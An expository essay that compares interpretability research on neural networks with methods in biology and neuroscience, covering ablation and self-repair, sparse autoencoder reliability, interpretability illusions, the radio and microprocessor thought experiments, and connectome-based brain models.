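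When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer raised the score of the model's top token more than it had before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the score. The researchers concluded that a weak effect from ablation does not show that a part is unimportant.

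They also found the effect puzzling, because organisms often inherit broken genes and so benefit from backups, but a language model never loses a layer in normal use. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, caused the effect, but this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) then looked for the effect on ordinary text in several families of models. They ablated single attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Compensation was widespread but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. Possibly 30% of it came from normalization, the step in which a model rescales its activations before producing an output. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling amplifies what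 is left.

Disabling part of a network can have side effects, roughly as a toxic reagent can in a biology experiment. In one small model, setting an attention head's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had been helping. Only normalization could have caused that increase. Replacing the output with one from unrelated text disturbs the model less, but both methods do more than remove the head.

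### Backups or brakes?

Geneticists revealed MyoD's role with a double knockout, and the same design works on neural networks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". The logit for "Mary" was initially 2.57 higher than for "John", and ablating all three heads reduced that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Ablating the three together with those eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

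Gong and colleagues also proved that no method that measures parts one at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their own method measures the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect increases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. To use it, someone must already know which heads to remove first.

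Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that "backup" is mostly the wrong idea. They point out that deleting a part tests only one level of damage, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on in an emergency from one that was responding all along. They therefore turned the signal from a few key neurons down by degrees while four models judged statements true or false. Within the range of normal activations, the contribution of a later part to the right verdict followed a straight line:

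E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when there is no signal, and −1 when the signal is that of the opposite answer. "Own" is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and γ is a fixed number for that part. An emergency backup's contribution would stay flat and then jump.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means that the part opposes the signal in the undamaged model and opposes it less as the signal fades. On this account, an ablation reduces opposition that was already present rather than activating dormant parts.

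If that is right, most compensation in networks resembles MyoD and Myf-5, where one gene was already suppressing another before the damage, rather than the zebrafish, whose cells react to the damage itself. The evidence is good but incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights visibly favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and on the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, so some parts may still be real backups.

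The parts that suppress the right name also seem to weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran similar name sentences through six Pythia models, in each case ablating enough heads to remove half a logit of support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up the whole loss and slightly more, while the largest, with 12 billion, was still 0.38 logits worse off. The suppressing parts were much stronger in the small model before the ablation, so it had more suppression to release. Ablation may therefore measure a part's contribution more accurately in larger models, though this is one task and 12 billion parameters is not large.

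### Growing up without a part

A knockout mouse lacks its gene from conception, and its development adjusts to the absence, whereas an ablated network has trained with the part in place and loses it partway through a run. Retraining the network without the part would be closer to a knockout, and can give a very different result. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that for one kind of normalization, which pools information along the whole sequence, the two methods differed by roughly a factor of ten. Ablation had removed a path that other parts also used, and the whole loss was attributed to the one component. The Myf-5 mutation had similarly disturbed a neighbouring gene.

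Retraining a model without a part works only for parts that a designer specified, such as a layer. No one can train Claude without its Texas features, because training creates them. Deleting every mention of Texas from the training text would change many other things too.

Ablation has practical advantages over gene knockouts. Researchers can restore the removed part immediately and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. To check that their result depended on those three heads in particular, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones that did similar damage. An equivalent control in mice would be impractical because it would require breeding 5,000 lines.

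### Seven more pairs

Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* and the Haiku paper supply most of the remaining comparisons.

| In biology | In neural networks | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Sparse autoencoder | Both reveal structure that earlier tools missed, including things nobody was looking for. | A microscope forms an image of what is there. An autoencoder learns its own way of dividing up the activations. |
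| Fluorescent label | Probe | Both show where one chosen thing is present. | A label marks a known molecule. A probe learns its target from examples and may detect information the model never uses. |
| Wiring diagram of a brain | Attribution graph | Both show which parts can influence which. | The wiring is the same whatever the animal sees. The graph covers one prompt and comes from an approximate copy of the model. |
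| Network motif, such as the feedforward loop | Recurring pattern in a circuit | The same shapes appear in both. | A motif's job in a cell can depend on timing, which has no clear equivalent within one pass through a network. |
| Gene with several effects (pleiotropy) | Neuron with several meanings (polysemanticity) | Removing one part can disturb several unrelated things. | Neurons probably mix meanings because of superposition. Genes have several effects for other reasons, such as the use of one protein in many tissues. |
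| Convergent evolution | Features that recur across models | Separate histories arrive at similar solutions. | Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation in very different surroundings. Many models train on much the same text. |
| Embryology | The study of training | The order in which parts form can help explain them. | An embryo develops from an inherited genome. A network starts from random weights. |

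These comparisons between the fields are inconsistent. In different parts of his note, Olah compares DNA with a network's weights, genes with neurons, and genes with features. He compares training with evolution in most of the note, but with an organism's development when he discusses anatomy. The inconsistency is harmless while each comparison is only a source of ideas, but it means that success with one lends little support to the others.

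### Which comparisons led to experiments?

The comparison with embryology has the best record, since it has led to a discovery. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the usual study of finished models with the anatomy of a mature organism, and the study of training with embryology. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) turned the comparison into a method. It treats short sequences of tokens as cells and replaces gene activity with a list of numbers, called susceptibilities, that reflect how the model's components take part in predicting the next token. Biologists often plot cells on a flat map so that cells with similar gene activity lie close together, and the paper did the same with token sequences at successive stages of training. The maps showed the growth of a circuit that researchers already knew, along with a structure that nobody had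 noticed. The token patterns were arranged in much the same way in four copies of the model trained from different random starts. The model was very small, with 3 million parameters.

In both fields, watching a system develop may not show why a change occurs. Gupta and colleagues tracked four Pythia models through training and found that suppression of the right name broadly rose and fell with earlier layers' tendency to favour that name too strongly. They suspect that the suppression develops to correct this excess, but note that the correlation does not establish it. An embryologist would test such an explanation by interfering with one process and observing the effect on the other.

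Convergent evolution is also a useful analogy because it gives a testable prediction, that models trained separately should develop the same features. Olah was cautious about how much to expect, since biological convergence usually involves abilities, such as flight. Two networks that share a feature are more like two species that evolved the same chemical, and two that share a circuit are more like two species in which the same mutation arose. The mixed results on rhyme planning show that this stricter kind of convergence can't be assumed.

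A motif is a small pattern of connections that appears in a network more often than expected by chance. Biologists first identified motifs in gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*, then found similar ones in yeast, plants and humans (*From Static to Dynamic*, 2025). In a feedforward loop, one part influences another both directly and through an intermediate. The loop is coherent if both routes push in the same direction (*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues recognised this pattern in the Dallas example, where Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas. They credit the classification to the biologist Uri Alon.

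But we can learn little from the name about what the loop does for Haiku. *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks* (2026) cites a work from Alon's group that calls the coherent loop a "sign-sensitive delay element". In a cell, such a loop can respond slowly when a signal appears and at once when it stops, which filters out brief flickers. Haiku's loop has no flickering signal to filter. The 2026 paper also cites *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*. Olah pointed out that the usual ways of finding motifs also assume that most parts are unconnected, which is not true of an ordinary neural network. Motifs have been more useful in image models, where he reports that spotting one pattern, the same circuit repeated at different orientations, simplified some early circuits by a factor of up to 50.

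The comparison between fluorescent labels and probes mainly supplies vocabulary, but the way biologists check their labels is worth copying. *Generation of a MyoD knock-in reporter mouse line* describes mice whose cells glow red when they make the MyoD protein. The researchers checked that the mice grew normally and made the usual amount of MyoD, in case the label had disturbed what it was meant to show. A probe doesn't disturb the network, but it also needs a check, such as Ma and Rui's intervention on the rhymes their probes had detected.

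The microscope, the wiring diagram and pleiotropy have so far supplied names and encouragement. On pleiotropy, Olah suggests in his note only that one field might possibly have lessons for the other. He also describes how image models commonly have detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture, while some of the largest have several more specialised versions instead. He considered comparing this to ecosystems, duplicated genomes and family trees of species, but thought none of them quite right.

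### A feature is not a cell

The main weakness of the comparison is that its basic unit, the feature, has nothing like a cell's membrane to mark its boundary. Two biologists looking at the same tissue will agree on where one cell stops and the next begins. A sparse autoencoder's list of features, called a dictionary, by contrast depends partly on the training run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an autoencoder's features depend on the random numbers used to start its training. They trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only those numbers. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. Some designs were more consistent than others, but features differed between runs in three models and at several layers. They concluded that a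 dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Two laboratories that ablate "the Texas feature" may remove different things if each has trained its own dictionary, whereas geneticists who knock out MyoD all disable the same gene. Most of the work on compensation avoids this problem by ablating heads, neurons or layers, which the architecture defines exactly, but those units rarely have a single meaning.

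More recent evidence makes the disagreement look less arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in similar form in a new training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

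Even the unstable features reflected something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that separate runs recovered the same small regions of activation space but divided them differently. For example, one run might find two features pointing in directions f₁ and f₂, while another finds f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Neither feature from the first run matches one from the second, but both pairs span the same plane. It may then make more sense to ablate the whole region than any one feature in it.

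The unstable features matter little on average, which is reassuring for most purposes. It is less reassuring for someone looking for hidden dangerous cognition, because a mechanism that is rarely active would also have little effect on average.

As a defender of the field could point out, geneticists worked productively with genes for decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of, which shows that a science can begin without a finished definition of its unit. But those early geneticists could breed the same flies in different laboratories and place the same genes in the same order along a chromosome. The stable features come close to that standard, though they were a minority in the test on Llama.

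## The radio and the microprocessor as tests of biologists' methods

The early geneticists made steady progress, but biologists can also accumulate findings for years without learning how the thing they study works. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) complained that this had happened in his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves. His colleagues were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, many contradictory. More than 23,000 papers had appeared on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed to grow more mysterious.

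Lazebnik followed a school mathematics teacher's advice to test a method on a problem with a known answer, and chose a broken radio. Two neuroscientists later used a computer chip, and interpretability researchers now run the same kind of test on neural networks.

### How biologists would repair a radio

The radio was an old transistor set that Lazebnik's wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly the number of molecules in a fairly complex cell signalling pathway. Lazebnik imagined a team of biologists who knew only that the box was supposed to play music.

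They would get a grant to buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that stopped working. Someone finds a wire without which there is no music. It leads to a long metal rod, which the team names the Most Important Component. In another laboratory, a student finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (They are presumably two aerials.)

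Eventually the biologists have catalogued every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. Sometimes this is enough to repair the radio. If a part that is red in working radios is black and smells burnt in the broken one, replacing it will probably work. Lazebnik thinks successes like this explain why drug companies keep asking for a "target". But his radio, like a cell, also has tunable parts. A few wrong settings can silence it while every part looks normal and is connected normally, and then the catalogue is almost no help in finding the fault.

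Lazebnik argued that an engineer could repair the radio because engineers have a formal language for describing circuits. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives a value for each part, so an engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it should do. Biologists instead draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with arrows. Lazebnik wanted them to learn a formal language too. Some colleagues thought cells were too complex for one, but he answered that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one. Others thought biologists knew too little to start calculating, but he argued that calculating would show them what was missing. When biochemists measured a reaction rate that disagreed with the calculated one, the difference could lead them to an undiscovered enzyme.

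Lazebnik's essay is a satire, and its argument has a weak point. A formal language lets engineers share a design that somebody already has, but biologists have to work out the design first. Lazebnik writes in a caption that his radio was still broken, partly because its circuit diagram was lost.

Interpretability researchers have one advantage over Lazebnik's biologists, because the arrows in an attribution graph have numerical values. The distinction between burnt and badly tuned parts is more worrying for them. A harmful behaviour that depends on one feature is like the burnt part, and someone with an incomplete catalogue of features might well find it. If the behaviour comes from slight changes to many weights, it is more like the badly tuned radio.

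### A chip with nothing hidden

Lazebnik's experiment was imaginary, but Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used standard methods from neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already stripped the casing from several chips with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The team then used this map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Neuroscientists have no comparable simulator of a brain, even for the small worm whose wiring diagram is complete.

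*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* served as the animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each one just started up and ran for ten seconds.

Jonas and Kording first imitated the study of brain damage. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. About 200 transistors were necessary for exactly two games, and 186 for only one. No transistor on the chip is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Each is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that circuit while starting up. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might mistakenly conclude that some of its cells were specialised for *Donkey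 Kong*.

The other analyses were misleading in similar ways. A few transistors, like some neurons in the visual system, responded to brightness: their switching rates depended strongly on how bright the latest dot on the screen was. Yet none of the five that Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, though physically there is only one type.

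Some findings were true. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly showed that the registers, where the chip keeps the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. But in *Pitfall*, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. A chip needs a clock, but knowing this doesn't explain how it computes.

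None of the analyses produced anything close to the correct explanation, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using circuits such as adders, and fetches the next one.

The result weakens one premise of the argument from biology, that networks are easier to study than cells because researchers can measure everything and repeat any experiment. Jonas and Kording could do both, so lack of data was not their problem. They think they would have learned more with better experiments and theories. Damaging a transistor, for example, would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

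A small team of engineers designed the 6502, whereas evolution shaped the brain and training shaped a language model. Jonas and Kording accept this as a reason for caution in generalizing from the chip, and add that brains are far more parallel and that a typical neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor. But most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small, has one type of part, and does the same thing every time. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

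The objection partly applies to neural networks. A chip runs every program on the same circuits, which is why so many transistors were necessary for all three games. Training may produce more specialised parts. In the small language model that Goodfire's researchers took apart, only about 2% of the pieces were necessary at any one point in the text. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of parts and different tests, but it suggests that removing part of a network could reveal more about what that part does than removing a transistor did. But superposition mixes a network's functions together, whereas engineers try to keep a chip's functions separate.

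### Mistakes that took biologists years to find

Biologists have made similar mistakes about real organisms. *The analysis of living systems can generate both knowledge and illusions* (Jose, 2020) sorts their experiments into six approaches and describes how each can mislead.

His best example of removing a part is the gene *pha-1*, without which a small worm fails to develop a throat. Biologists concluded that the gene's protein was a master regulator that directed the throat's development. Later work showed that the protein is an antidote to a toxin that the mother passes on. If researchers remove both the toxin and the antidote, the worm grows a normal throat. The first experiment was sound and repeatable, but the obvious explanation was wrong. Removing a part can also make it look unimportant when other parts compensate for its loss, as in the mice without MyoD.

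Measuring tools have also misled biologists. Cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, and biologists had a standard technique for detecting one of them. After about 17 years, they discovered that the technique could not distinguish this tag from a similar one, so their earlier results had combined the two in unknown proportions. Sparse autoencoders could cause the same kind of error if a feature with one label responds to two things.

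Jose recommends combining approaches that fail in different ways, and having scientists state which approaches support each conclusion. He is most impressed when researchers rebuild a behaviour from its parts. For example, biologists have mixed three proteins with ATP, the cell's fuel, and reproduced a chemical rhythm that occurs in living cells. A working reconstruction like this shows that the parts are enough to produce the behaviour, while removing a part shows at most that the system needs it.

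All of these errors were found, which counts in biology's favour. But correcting them took years, and companies often replace a language model within months.

### Finding a mechanism that is already there

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on artificial systems that people already understand, and interpretability researchers have since built some. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) created 86 small networks, built like language models, with known circuits. For most of the networks, they started from a short program and chose which parts of the network should carry out each step. During training, they repeatedly swapped activations between runs and penalised the network whenever a chosen part did not behave like its step or any other part affected the answer.

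They then ran five methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. A slow method that tests connections by intervening on them did best, though a faster one that estimates the same effects mathematically did about as well. A simpler estimate performed poorly. Earlier comparisons could not rank some of these methods because they relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which might have been wrong.

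Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, using a network trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary and John task. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best method scored 0.81, so these tools recover real mechanisms, but with errors. Measuring the exact effect of each connection, one at a time, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this method did poorly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the separate effects of connections may not predict what happens when several are removed at once.

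These networks are tiny, and most perform a single task. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case check because a method that fails on it is unlikely to be reliable on a large model. They left out sparse autoencoders because the networks have too few features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, filled that gap with artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and used them as the true features. Each artificial activation x was a sum

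x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

where f is a feature's direction, c is its strength, and b is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had exactly the right number of features, and Korznikov and colleagues set them to use the right number at once, advantages that nobody has with a real model.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider a decent score. But three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common.

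An autoencoder can therefore reproduce most of the activity and still miss most of the concepts, including rare ones that could matter when searching for hidden dangerous cognition. The test may be unfair to autoencoders because the artificial features, unlike real concepts, were independent of one another. But Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder.

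The evidence also doesn't show that everyone should use TopK. It recovered 99.9% of the features in artificial data when all were equally common, but Paulo and Belrose found that on real language models, its features depended more on the random starting numbers than an older design's did.

### Meaning in random directions

A method that finds true mechanisms may also report false ones, so researchers test their tools on cases where there should be nothing to find. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021).

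The researchers were trying to label BERT's neurons by looking at the sentences that activated each neuron most. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to historical events, or perhaps to sentences beginning with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

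Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, and in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in BERT's activation space, which nobody would expect to mean anything. They both found one in only 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences, so they were not simply seeing patterns everywhere.

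This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and alike. The pattern they share is real, but it is a property of a cluster of sentences that the direction happens to point at. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less common, so they did not conclude that all directions are meaningless. They recommended checking every label on several collections of text.

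In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a harsher version of the test to sparse autoencoders. They replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, so that the resulting models had learned nothing. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the random models.

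They judged the features with a common automatic score. One language model reads text that activates a feature and describes the feature. A language model then uses the description to guess where the feature is active in other examples. In many cases, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. This held more for large models than for small ones.

A random network contains some structure, because text has structure and random weights preserve much of it. If the word "dog" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, some direction inside will respond to "dog", and an autoencoder can find it. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

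The trained models' features were better, however. They became less tied to particular words in the later layers, as one would expect of abstract concepts, whereas the random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture what a trained model has learned, but they object that the usual score gives as much credit for finding a feature that detects the word "dog" as for a discovery about the model's reasoning.

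Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they allowed each feature's direction to move only slightly from a random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one. In a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak, the restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

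These comparisons are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they look, because directions that could move only "slightly" could still turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In a space with thousands of dimensions, that leaves a lot of room for learning. When the directions could not move at all, the score for editing facts fell to around 0.6. Training the directions therefore helps, but a high score on any of these tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

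*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures across the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. The paper recommends also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test. If the real network gives a stronger result than all of them, this would happen by chance at most 1 time in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

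### Predicting the wrong answer

The best reply to this is that researchers can go beyond describing what activates a feature and use their explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. An illusory explanation should usually fail that test.

One of Mueller and colleagues' experiments shows how demanding such a prediction can be. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 and gets 42. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If researchers have found the activations that represent the carried digit, they can copy them from the second sum into the first, and the model should leave out the carried 1 and answer 32.

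The prediction often failed. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer, and in Gemma-2 2B no method did better than 44%. The methods may have targeted the wrong place in the models, or these models may not add by carrying. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds along two parallel paths, though its own explanation describes carrying the 1. On multiple-choice science questions, similar predictions of the model's answer were correct up to 100% of the time. A test that an explanation can clearly fail is much more useful than a plausible label. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better in these tests than ordinary neurons.

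Jonas and Kording didn't try this kind of experiment on their chip. They disabled transistors and checked whether *Donkey Kong* still started, which is an intervention but doesn't test a prediction about what a transistor does. To run an equivalent experiment, they would have had to suspect that the chip had registers, then overwrite the number in one and predict the result of the next addition.

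Interventions can also mislead, though researchers disagree about how often. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing activations along a chosen direction can switch on a pathway the model does not normally use, which gives the predicted result for the wrong reason. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed the method being criticized, objected that Makelov's definition of an illusion was so broad that it covered good explanations too. They credited the paper with moving the field forward, but blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method.

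The risk is greatest when researchers train a tool to find the activations that give the predicted answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that a flexible enough tool can match an algorithm to a network that does not implement it, even a random one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that more flexible, non-linear tools made substantially better predictions in a competition based on the same benchmark. Some of that improvement may come from the tools rather than the models, and running the tools on randomised networks would help to show how much.

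The experiment in which Haiku answered "Sacramento" meets this standard fairly well. The researchers adjusted the strength of their interventions, but they did not train anything to produce that answer. Most of the other feature labels in their graphs have not been tested this way, and rest on the kind of reading that went wrong with neuron 221.

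## The fully mapped worm and the fully recorded network

Jonas and Kording recorded everything in a chip and still failed to understand it, which casts doubt on the argument that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because researchers can observe everything in them. Two small cases are good tests of how much this access helps: a worm whose nervous system biologists mapped 40 years ago, and a network that only adds two numbers.

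### Six advantages over neuroscience

Olah made the argument in most detail in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He wrote that he knew little about neuroscience but was often struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he listed six reasons.

A neuroscientist can make only noisy recordings of some of an animal's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. A researcher studying an artificial network can record every neuron on millions of images and go back later for anything they missed. A map of a brain's connections usually leaves out how strong each one is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, but a network's weights give both. Many networks also use the same weights in many places. An image model, for example, applies one edge detector across the whole picture, so researchers only have to understand it once. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct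 neurons in the early visual layers of the image model InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

Olah's other three advantages concern experiments. Researchers can start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a neuron responds strongly. If this produces a complete dog's head, the neuron probably detects more than ears or fur. Researchers can also switch off any neuron, set it to any value, or rewrite single weights. Finally, they can all study the same network. A neuroscientist permanently loses access to a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies, but Olah's colleagues all knew a particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector.

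Olah had image models in mind, and not all of this carries over to language models. Words can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can, so it is harder to generate the text that a neuron responds to most. Language models do reuse their weights at every position in the text, but they still have billions of different weights.

Eric Ho makes the boldest version of the argument, and he has an interest in the answer because his company, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. He calls the access "perfect" and writes that whatever happens in a model is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". The "if" clause is a large qualification. Potts is more careful. He says only that networks should be easier to understand "on the face of it", and he allows that current approaches may not succeed.

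### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify the same ones in every animal. In 1986, John White and three colleagues published a diagram of the connections between them, the first *connectome*. The review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes how people spent a decade tracing neurons through printed electron-microscope images with felt-tip pens. The diagram had a major gap among the neurons that run along the worm's belly, but newer versions are more complete and cover both sexes and the muscles.

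Biologists still can't explain all of the worm's behaviour. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome*, reports that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneurons (cells that mainly connect other neurons) remain largely unknown. Researchers understand the circuits for following chemical traces fairly well, because they had good tests of that behaviour, but they know much less about the circuits that handle signals from inside the body.

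Part of the trouble is that the wiring diagram leaves out a lot. An electron microscope can show a synapse, the contact across which one neuron signals to another, but not always how strong its effect is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The worm's AFD neuron, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but excites it by another chemical route. Neurons also send some signals without synapses, by releasing small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this signalling, based on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. Several of the most connected neurons in that map had hardly been studied before.

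For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and recorded the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring diagram.

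Pairs of neurons for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more, but its predictions of the size of each response were less accurate than using the same average figure for every pair. Many directly connected neurons had no detectable effect on each other, and some had a strong effect despite having no direct connection. Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the simulation's connections to best fit the measurements, without adding new connections. The fit improved but was still poor. Worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides matched the diagram better than normal worms did, though still not well. In 53 pairs, the signal seemed to travel only by the wireless route.

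The same pair of neurons might also respond on one trial and not on the next, and sometimes the response changed from excitation to inhibition. This variation may reflect the worm's recent history, its internal state, or differences between individuals.

The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring diagram did, so whole-brain recording added knowledge. But Randi and colleagues had to immobilise the worms, and the engineered strain was unhealthy and crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less when free to move. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no simulation of the worm yet included neuropeptides, and computational models of its brain could make predictions only over a few seconds.

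### Fly brains on a computer

A wiring diagram can still predict a surprising amount. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated the roughly 127,000 neurons of a fruit fly's central brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign from a prediction of which chemical the sending neuron releases, which left only one number in the model for them to choose.

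They tested it on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, or feeding tube. The researchers activated 106 types of neuron in the simulation, one type at a time, and the model predicted that 11 of them would trigger this movement. In living flies, 10 of those 11 did trigger it. Of the 95 types that the model predicted would do nothing, 4 had some effect. The model was therefore about 95% accurate, but predicting "nothing" every time would have scored 87%, so the 10 out of 11 is more impressive. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, activating the sugar-sensing neurons triggered the movement in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

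The model's failures were informative too. One type of neuron, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea depends on neuropeptides. The model's neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect.

The fly model probably did better than the worm simulation partly because it was tested on an easier question. Shiu and colleagues asked whether a signal would reach the proboscis through a fairly short pathway, whereas Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be in each of thousands of pairs of neurons. Wiring diagrams have also been useful for generating hypotheses. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a group of fly visual neurons that biologists had divided into two subtypes. The wiring diagram led researchers to identify a third subtype and hypothesize that the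 group helps the fly see shapes and edges, which later recordings confirmed.

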